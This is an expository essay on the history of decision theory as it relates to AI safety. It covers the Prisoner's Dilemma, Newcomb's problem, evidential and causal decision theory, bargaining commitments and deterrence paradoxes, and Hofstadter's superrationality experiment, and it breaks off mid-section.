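# Where AI-safety decision theory came from: superrationality, constrained maximization, resolute choice and programs that read each other

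## The Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the standard answers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory covers cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. Since 2008, a group of writers on AI safety has proposed several new decision theories. An agent that follows them will cooperate with a copy of itself where the textbook advice is to cheat. Philosophers, game theorists, and Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist and magazine columnist, had defended much the same conduct decades earlier on different grounds. Most of the arguments from both periods concern two puzzles, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

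### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American military research institute RAND Corporation, came up with the Prisoner's Dilemma in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspected bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the confessor walks free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on minor firearms charges.

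Keeping silent is the cooperative move, and confessing is defection. Writers on the game usually replace the sentences with numbers. A common choice is the following, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers measure how much a player wants each outcome, all things considered, so they already include any sympathy for the other player. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. One option *dominates* another if it does better whatever the other player does or whatever the world is like. Here defection dominates cooperation for Row and, by symmetry, for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by both cooperating.

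Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both cooperate, either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Allowing players to choose at random adds no further equilibrium, since giving cooperation any positive probability lowers that player's expected payoff whatever the other does.

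The argument for defection is hard to attack because it assumes very little. A player does not need to know the other's payoffs, believe the other is rational, or guess what the other will do. But the argument also ignores anything a player might know about how the other thinks, and defenders of cooperation have mostly focused on this omission.

In a repeated game, a player who expects to meet the same partner again can punish a defection. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, provided that nobody knows in advance which round is the last. If the players do know, both will defect in the last round, so they lose nothing by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. The dispute about rationality is over the one-shot game, in which the players have no way to make a binding agreement.

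### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the other puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes him calling it "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick published the puzzle in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. One, transparent in most retellings, holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

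| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. But one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000.

The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding these up, and taking the act with the highest total. Newcomb's problem showed that this rule can be read in two ways, which use different probabilities. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects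 have the highest expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978.

Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, gives both rules in compact form. Let S range over the possible states of the world that the agent cannot influence, and A be an act. Then

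- EDT maximizes the sum of P(S given A) × V(S and A);
- CDT maximizes the sum of P(S) × V(S and A).

Nozick said only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put the figure at 90%, and EDT then yields

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000;
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

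So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. The agent can't now change what is in the box, so p is the same for both choices. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. CDT therefore favours two-boxing by $1,000, whatever p is and however good the predictor is.

The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability q whichever way the agent chooses, EDT favours one-boxing when $1,000,000 × q exceeds $1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q, that is, when q is above 0.5005.

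"Right 90% of the time" is ambiguous, though, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The calculation needs the probability of the forecast given the choice, but a track record might instead supply the probability of the choice given the forecast, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10 of 1,000 players and is right about 9, and forecasts two-boxing for the other 990 and is right about 891. Both kinds of forecast are 90% accurate, but 108 people one-box and only 9 of them find a million dollars. One-boxing still comes out ahead under EDT, with an expected payoff of about $83,000 against $2,100 for two-boxing, but that is far less than the $900,000 it would be worth if 90% were the probability of the forecast given the choice.

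Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives perhaps the clearest case for two-boxing. In it, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice without hearing it, and it seems odd to go against the advice of someone better informed who wants only to help.

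Nozick argued for two-boxing with a different example. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing academia would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since a career cannot change who one's father was. The argument is that if evidence without influence gives the son no reason to choose baseball, it gives no reason to take only one box either.

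Nozick repeated the gene example in Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, but warned that one cannot settle a hard case just by pointing to a similar easy one, because some difference between them might explain why only one is hard. One possible difference is that the predictor forecasts the agent's own deliberation and the gene does not.

One objection to two-boxing is that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, answered that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". A two-boxer can accept every fact about who gets rich and deny that it bears on what to do once the boxes are in place. This position is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the purpose of rationality is to get the money. Schmidtz and Wright take an intermediate position. They would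 two-box if they were sure that the choice had no influence on the contents, and one-box if they could not rule it out. With a predictor that never errs, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the choice influences the contents is enough to cancel the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing. Some one-boxers may therefore accept CDT but doubt the stipulation that the choice cannot influence the contents.

People have never agreed on how many boxes to take. Of the first 148 readers' letters that Nozick reviewed for Gardner's column, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

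### A dilemma with a near-copy is a Newcomb problem

Nozick had already noticed a likeness between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams 1975) describes the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem, and *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the two are the same problem.

Lewis began by changing the prisoners' payoffs. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because taking the thousand, which counts as defection, dominates, yet both prisoners do better if both leave it than if both take it. Newcomb's problem has the same payoff table, with the predictor in place of the other prisoner. The only difference is that the million in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor forecasting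 that the player will leave the thousand, rather than on another prisoner leaving his.

Lewis removed this difference in stages. The forecast need not come before the choice, so long as the choice does not influence it. Nobody even has to make a forecast. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* serve as one. The best such process is to simulate me, by putting a replica of me in a replica of my situation and seeing what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. It does not have to be accurate, since with these sums EDT and CDT recommend different choices whenever its estimated reliability is above 0.5005. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, namely the other prisoner.

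It follows that someone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable and someone who cooperates because their partner is similar hold, in Lewis's phrase, "one opinion in two guises". Two-boxing and defecting likewise express a single opinion. Lewis himself favored two-boxing and defecting, no matter how alike the prisoners are or how certain they are of deciding alike.

The threshold is low largely because of the sums Lewis chose. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, let q be the probability that the other player does the same as I do. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. EDT favours cooperation only if q is above 5/7, about 71%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4. CDT still favours defection at every value of q.

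Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are common, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are. José Luis Bermúdez, a contributor to the collection that Gallow reviews, denies this. He argues that in realistic cases an agent can learn nearly everything there is to learn about the prediction before acting. The act itself then provides no further evidence, so EDT agrees with CDT. This objection has some force for ordinary partners in crime but less for an exact copy, because until I know what I will do, my choice is still evidence about my copy's.

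### Act, disposition and plan

Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday. On Tuesday, CDT recommends taking both boxes. But on Monday, before the scan, it recommends becoming a one-boxer, because that will *cause* the predictor to put in the million. If the predictor is 90% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers, a one-boxer can expect $900,000 and a two-boxer $101,000, so an agent who follows CDT should be willing on Monday to pay a hypnotist up to $799,000 to be turned into a one-boxer.

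Which *act* is best, given how things now stand, is a separate question from which *disposition* is best to have. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, which others may be able to detect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of CDT can consistently hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and that one-boxing is irrational. On the explanatory website Arbital, *Newcomb's Problem* has the two-boxer likewise concede that the predictor rewards irrational dispositions, but reply that by now the box is already full or already empty. Proving that a disposition is beneficial therefore doesn't prove that the acts it leads to are rational. That conclusion needs a further premise, which people have disputed for decades.

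Unlike a disposition, a *plan* is something the agent adopts on purpose and must decide again at each step whether to follow. Some readers wrote to Gardner that if the predictor was still watching them, they would firmly decide on one box and hope to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked, "They gave the predictor too little credit." A plan to one-box earns the million only if the agent is going to carry it out, and an agent who follows CDT will not do so when the time comes to choose.

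The same difficulty arises without Newcomb's predictor. David Hume described two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other in turn. But the farmer who gets help today would have no reason to return it tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the farmer who harvests first would want to adopt a plan to return the favour, because it leads to 3 instead of 1. But once the corn is in, keeping to the plan yields 3 and dropping it yields 5.

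One remedy is *precommitment*, a step taken now, often at some sacrifice, that removes or penalizes a later option. An agent who arranged on Monday to forfeit $2,000 for touching the transparent box would one-box on Tuesday even when following CDT. It is harder to say whether a rational agent could carry out the best plan without precommitting.

### The rationalist decision theorists

The AI-safety writers, called the *rationalist decision theorists* here, gathered around the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (TDT) is the rule to choose as if determining the output of the abstract computation that one carries out. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the rule to follow the policy that looks best before taking one's observations into account.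 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put forward *functional decision theory* (FDT), the successor to TDT, in 2017. All three theories recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a copy of oneself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, as does EDT. They agree with CDT rather than EDT in cases like Nozick's inherited disease, where nothing in the set-up depends on how the agent reasons. An agent who follows any of the three will defect against a machine that cooperates whatever anyone else does, so none of them favours cooperation as such.

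## Threats, promises and useful irrationality in bargaining theory, 1950s to 1980s

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can profit by making one of its own options worse, for example by arranging to forfeit $2,000 if it touches the transparent box. Economists had worked out why worsening an option can help before Newcomb thought of his puzzle. They were thinking about wage talks, tariffs and nuclear weapons, and they mostly assumed that an agent needs an outside device, such as a contract or a reputation, to hold it to a threat or a promise. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers began to ask whether a rational agent could keep to its threats and promises without such a device.

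### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a famous book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it used all the time. He set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

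His simplest example is a house that a buyer values at $20,000, which the seller knows. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but nobody will believe him if he just announces that limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

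Schelling also pointed out the weaknesses of this tactic. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party gets nothing. The seller could also bind himself first, to a price of $19,000. If they bargain by letter and their letters cross, both may be bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Binding oneself helps only if the other side learns of it in time and has not done the same.

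A threat can work in the same way. Someone who warns that he will fight if attacked, and would want to fight back anyway, is only giving information. Schelling was more interested in threats that the threatener has no wish to carry out, before or after the event, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out, so he loses nothing by making it. He therefore has a reason to commit himself to the act even though he would have no reason to perform it.

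Promises also need to be binding. The legal right to be sued is useful to a company, which would have trouble borrowing money without it. One of the small games in the essay has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Schelling treats it in the orthodox way. To cooperate, the players need the second mover to be able to make a binding promise if they move in turn, and both of them to be able to if they move simultaneously. Where no court will enforce the promise, they can try to turn the one-shot game into a repeated one by dividing the exchange into small steps. Two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did can alternate small donations, so that neither risks more than one small donation at a time.

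Schelling also noticed that irrationality, like a contract, can make a threat believable. A man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Obstinacy or stupidity can also protect the target of a threat, since there is no point in threatening someone who won't listen or won't understand. But the threatener has to see this trait before he commits himself, because afterwards it only ensures that both sides suffer.

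### Nash, Ellsberg and the credibility of a threat

The mathematician John Nash formally modeled threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each player first names a threat, and then each states a demand. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. If not, the rules force both to carry out their threats. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what they would get if the threats were carried out.

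Suppose the players have a total of v to divide, can transfer payoffs one for one, and would be left with a and b if they carried out their threats. The first player then gets (v + a − b)/2. If they have $10 to divide and would both get nothing without an agreement, each gets $5. If the first player can threaten an act that would cost him $1 and the other player $3, he gets (10 − 1 + 3)/2 = $6. He gains from a threat that would hurt him, as long as it would hurt the other player more. Nash saw that people don't usually want to carry out their threats, so he assumed a mechanism that compels them to. Schelling's essay is largely about where a bargainer might find such a mechanism in real life.

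Full compulsion is more than a threatener needs, however. Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured in Boston in 1959 on *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. He analysed a threat by asking how likely punishment must seem to the victim before giving in looks better than resisting. A constructed example shows how low this threshold can be:

| | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
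|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 0 | 0 |
| **Attack, no punishment** | 2 | −4 |
| **Attack, then punishment** | −10 | −9 |

If the attacker thinks that punishment has probability p, the expected payoff from attacking is 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p. This is negative when p is above 1/6, so the defender can deter an attack by seeming just over 1/6 likely to punish it. But once an attack has happened, punishing it lowers the defender's payoff by another 5 and recovers nothing.

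In another of the lectures, *The Political Uses of Madness*, Ellsberg considered leaders who seem mad enough to do what no sane person would, with Hitler as his main case. In the example above, the attacker is deterred if the defender seems 20% likely to fly into a rage and punish, but not if the defender is known to be sane.

A real disposition to punish hurts the defender only if deterrence fails. Suppose a fraction f of attackers will attack regardless, because they misread the threat or are mad themselves. A defender who always punishes then loses 9f on average, while one who never punishes is always attacked and loses 4. The disposition is worth having as long as f is below 4/9.

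### Selten's test

Nash equilibrium does not separate credible threats from empty ones, partly because of how game theorists represented games. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that John von Neumann had reduced games with many moves to a single stage at which each player chooses a complete strategy. In the one-stage version of the example, "stay at home" and "punish any attack" form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker would go from 0 to −10 by attacking, and the defender loses nothing by planning to punish, because the attacker stays at home and the defender never has to carry out the plan.

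The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard in 1965 and refined it in 1975. A set of strategies is *subgame perfect* if it is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and of every subgame. A subgame is what remains of the game from a point where the players know everything that has happened so far, even if they would never reach that point by following their strategies. In a game like this one, we can apply the test by working backwards from the end. After an attack, the defender gets −9 by punishing and −4 by not punishing, and so does not punish. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking yields 2 and not attacking yields 0, so an unpunished attack is the only subgame perfect outcome.

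Precommitment can still protect the defender, but only by changing the game. Suppose that, before the attacker moves, the defender can give up 1 unit of payoff to install a machine that retaliates automatically. The attacker then doesn't attack, and the defender ends up with −1 instead of −4. Installing the machine is subgame perfect, but merely promising oneself to punish is not, because the promise doesn't change any later payoff.

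Selten's reasoning also explains why Hume's farmers don't help each other. In both cases a player does badly because everyone can predict that he will later choose whatever is best for him at that point. Subgame perfection describes how players will act if they all choose this way at every point and know this about each other, but it does not prove that a rational player has to choose this way.

### Kavka on intentions

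In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what follows if bluffing, often the obvious solution, won't work. He imagined a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate, and whose enemy would probably learn through leaks or spies if the threat was insincere. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and keep them from dominating the post-war world. But it would be wrong, because it would also kill many millions of innocent people and the fallout might wipe out humanity. Kavka assumed that when a disaster on this scale is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results, provided the risk of committing an atrocity is small.

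Kavka concluded that it would be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most moralists had assumed the opposite, because they thought an intention was as bad as the act intended. Kavka replied that intentions can have effects apart from the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention, if it works, prevents the situation in which the agent would have to act on it.

But Kavka also argued that a good and rational agent cannot form this intention to retaliate, because it knows it would have conclusive moral reasons not to. An agent that did not treat those reasons as conclusive would not be good, and one that did but still intended to retaliate would not be rational. Vowing to retaliate would only be *trying* to form the intention. A vengeful agent would have no such difficulty, so the good agent might have a duty to corrupt itself, perhaps through re-education, until it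 was willing to retaliate. Strategists had already considered handing the decision to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful, and Kavka added the option of handing it to the defender's own corrupted future self.

One objection is that good people would probably fail to corrupt themselves and should bluff instead. Kavka answered that a person can try both, and that if the disaster is bad enough, even a small extra chance of preventing it justifies the attempt. He admitted that few real situations would meet all his conditions, since bluffing usually has a fair chance of working.

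An agent that makes a deterrent threat hopes never to carry it out, so it is easy to be vague about what the agent really intends. Kavka ruled out this vagueness in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you have the intention, the money will be in your bank account by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

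You would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You know this now, and if you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not intend to drink. The contract also rules out workarounds such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

The puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, with the scanner in place of the predictor. Kavka kept his character from treating drinking as evidence of having won. The character looks for evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, but learns either that there were no earlier players or that past winners drank less often than past losers. Kavka argued that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like, because intentions depend on reasons for acting and beliefs depend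 on evidence. The billionaire's million dollars gives the character a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

Kavka allowed that a promise to oneself might help one of "those strange people" who take pride in never breaking such promises. Edward McClennen and other philosophers later argued that a rational agent can carry out plans without an external commitment device, so keeping such promises seems less strange than Kavka suggested.

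### Gauthier and Lewis on carrying out the threat

David Gauthier, who was developing a theory of rational cooperation on similar lines, accepted much of Kavka's analysis and drew the opposite conclusion about the act. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, breaks down the argument of Gauthier's *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) into steps, which come to this:

1. Forming the intention to retaliate has the highest expected utility, so it is rational.
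2. An agent cannot rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to perform.
3. Retaliating, if deterrence fails, is therefore rational.

Kavka accepted something close to step 2, but he started from the irrationality of retaliating and concluded that a rational agent could not form the intention. Logic alone doesn't determine which direction to reason in. MacIntosh remarks that Gauthier appears to argue that something must be true because it would be useful if it were.

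Gauthier's defence was that an agent should maximize when choosing its dispositions or policies, not again at every act. He held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was best to adopt. Someone who recalculates after the attack will decide not to retaliate, and an enemy who knows this will not be deterred. In the example above, the person who recalculates gets −4, while someone who sticks to the policy of retaliating gets 0, at least if the attacker is rational.

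David Lewis replied the same year in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He agreed that forming the intention to retaliate could be rational, but denied that this shows retaliating to be rational. Gauthier had argued that one cannot consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming the intention and retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He wrote that "the sad thing" is that the right act may cause the wrong one. He treated Newcomb's problem the same way, granting that irrational people get rich but still taking both boxes.

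In a footnote, Lewis gave the best argument against his own view. Muttering "I shall retaliate" does not create an intention to retaliate. To create one, you would have to implant something in yourself that will motivate you, and this would have to be a desire. But retaliating would then satisfy that desire, so it seems to be rational after all. Lewis answered that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, since the new desire would clash with all your others. He dismissed the idea that any of this applied to actual American policy, and called the paradoxical case of nuclear deterrence "completely bogus".

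Lewis's position is coherent, but a rational agent who accepts it may find it hard to form the intention to retaliate. Gauthier's position faces an objection on its own terms, which MacIntosh credits to Mark Vorobej. The best disposition to have is retaliatory before an attack but forgiving after it, so if acts should express the best disposition, it is unclear why they should express the earlier one. Gauthier replied that, when adopting the policy, the agent had already considered the possibility that deterrence would fail, so considering it again would be double counting. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing because the policy might have prevented an attack when the agent adopted it, and now it can't.

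Gauthier later gave up part of the argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he warned that he sometimes departed significantly from his earlier work. His new theory supported keeping sincere assurances but not carrying out failed threats, and MacIntosh contrasts it with the 1984 theory in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. The payoffs may be a reason to treat the two differently. With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers, a farmer who returns his neighbour's help gets 3, which is better than the 1 he would have got without offering any assurance. A defender who punishes an attack gets −9, which is worse than the −4 he would have got without making a threat.

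### Parfit's rational irrationality

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) may contain the clearest case for Lewis's side. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children one after another unless he opens his safe. Even if he opens it, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. The robber can no longer get anything from him with threats, and the man won't call the police while he is in this state. Parfit, who took the idea from Schelling, concluded that it is rational for the man to make himself irrational, but that what he does under the drug is still irrational.

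Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour does serve his ends, because it convinces the robber. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changed the story to answer this objection. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, and nothing the man does afterwards has any good effect. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If acts inherit their rationality from useful dispositions, burning the manuscripts is rational, which is very hard to believe.

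Parfit's other case is less one-sided. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver will take him home for a large reward, but the man can't pay until they get there. He is entirely self-interested and can't lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he won't pay. The driver sees this in his face and leaves him behind. Decision theorists now call the case Parfit's hitchhiker.

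If the man had been trustworthy, he would have got home and paid the driver, which he would much prefer to being stranded. Parfit agreed that the man has every reason to become trustworthy if he can. But he denied that this refutes the theory that one should always do what is best for oneself. Under that theory, too, the man should become trustworthy, although paying the driver would still be irrational.

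The two cases differ in a way that matters for Gauthier, though. Burning the manuscripts is a side effect of the drug, which would protect the man just as well if he didn't burn them. The driver, however, has to expect to be paid. A self-interested person could be glad he took the drug and still regret the fire. But he can't be glad that the driver trusted him and also wish he had been someone who would not pay. This doesn't prove that paying is rational, but it makes Parfit's verdict harder to accept in the driver's case than in the robber's.

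### Emotions as commitment devices

People seldom have a drug or a retaliation machine to hand, but the economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger and guilt often commit them as a binding contract would. In one example, Smith covets Jones's $200 leather briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. If Jones cares only about money, he won't sue, and Smith, knowing this, will take the briefcase. If Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to sue anyway, he will leave it alone. Guilt similarly makes promises more credible, because someone who would feel bad about cheating is a safer partner.

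Schelling had remarked that pretending to be vengeful is easiest for people who really are. Frank argued that this is because emotions show in the face and voice, and most people can't fully control the muscles and the blushing that reveal them. If everyone could easily fake a conscience, people would soon stop trusting the signs of one.

Frank expected some cheats to survive. Checking a partner's character takes effort, and honest people will skip it when cheats are rare. If checking lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and reliably finds a cooperative partner, then under the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs a cooperator who checks gets 2.7. One who doesn't check gets 3h on average, where h is the share of cooperators. Above h = 0.9, checking isn't worth the effort, so defectors can exploit cooperators who don't check, and multiply. Below 0.9, cooperators check and deal only with each other,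 which leaves defectors with 1 each. The population settles at about 90% cooperators.

Frank's theory explains how people who are not always calculating can end up richer than people who are, but it does less to settle the dispute about rationality. If guilt makes cheating feel worse than the extra money is worth, the honest person is doing what he most wants to do. The numbers in his payoff table were wrong because they left out the guilt, and once they include it, he is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

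## The argument from symmetry and Hofstadter's superrationality, 1966 to 1985

The argument from symmetry supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing the payoffs. Frank's honest people cooperate because guilt changes what they want, and Schelling's bargainers cooperate because a contract changes what they would get. The argument from symmetry relies instead on the players knowing that they are equally rational and face the same problem. If the same move is rational for both, they will both make it, and they do better if that move is cooperation than if it is defection.

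### Rapoport and Davis

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict, made this argument in his book *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, restated it and used it to design programs that cooperate with copies of themselves. The argument starts from the usual assumption in game theory that both players are completely rational and know everything about the situation, including each other's rationality. Row can therefore regard Column as someone very like himself in a position exactly like his own. Whatever Row decides, Column will decide too, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, this rules out the outcomes in which one player gets 5 and the other 0, leaving Row with 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

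According to Howard, Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later supported a different solution. He seems to have cared more about what the dilemma implied for the definition of rationality. Marinoff's *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Rapoport's view that either rationality is ill-defined in such games, or the definition used for zero-sum games has paradoxical results there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who look after themselves can both end up worse off than they might have been, which is impossible in a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. Rapoport later suggested splitting rationality into individual and collective rationality.

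The philosopher Lawrence Davis took up the argument in 1977 and defended it again in 1985. He held that cooperation is rational in the one-shot game under certain conditions, as *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) explains. Arguments of this kind have roughly the following steps:

1. Both players are rational, and both know it.
2. They face the same problem, which has only one rational solution.
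3. They will therefore make the same move.
4. Each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
5. Each should therefore cooperate.

Someone who argues from dominance can accept the first four steps. On this view, two rational players will make the same move, and both will defect. The dispute is over whether a player's preference between the two matching outcomes is a reason to choose one move over the other.

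Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, rejects the argument from symmetry because the players' choices are causally independent. A prisoner who has decided to keep silent, and expects her partner to do the same, can see that she would do even better by confessing, so her decision is unstable. A defender of the argument will reply that her partner would have the same second thoughts. That reply will satisfy a follower of EDT but not a follower of CDT, who wants to know what her own second thoughts would cause.

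### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter introduced readers of *Scientific American* to the Prisoner's Dilemma in May 1983. The standard analysis of the one-shot game bothered him, so he wrote to twenty friends asking them to play it for real money. He reported the results and gave his own solution in his June and September 1983 columns, which *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints with later postscripts.

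Each friend had to phone in a single letter, C or D, which would count as that friend's move against each of the other nineteen. The magazine paid the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 in dollars. If everyone cooperated, each would get 19 × $3 = $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter told his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could. They were not to consult anyone, try to beat the others or plan to share the winnings. He added that they were all about equally bright.

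Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, or $43 in total. Each cooperator received $3 from each of the other five cooperators, or $15. Even the defectors got less than the $57 each player would have received if everyone had cooperated. But a single defector who switched to cooperating would have received only $18.

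Most of the defectors Hofstadter quotes relied on dominance. David Policansky opened his call with "Okay, Hofstadter, give me the $19!", so he apparently expected the others to reason as he did, and he still defected. Sidney Nagel lost sleep trying to justify cooperation, but decided that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments had shown how well cooperative strategies can do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single game. Martin Gardner got lost in guesses about other people's guesses, remarked that the problem was like Newcomb's paradox, and defected with a sigh.

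Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's own reasoning. He assumed that everyone would go through the same mental process he did. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he expected six or seven cooperators, and worked out that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. Hofstadter objected that this calculation favours defection however many people cooperate. Buresh had assumed that the others would share his hesitation, but not that they would reach the same decision.

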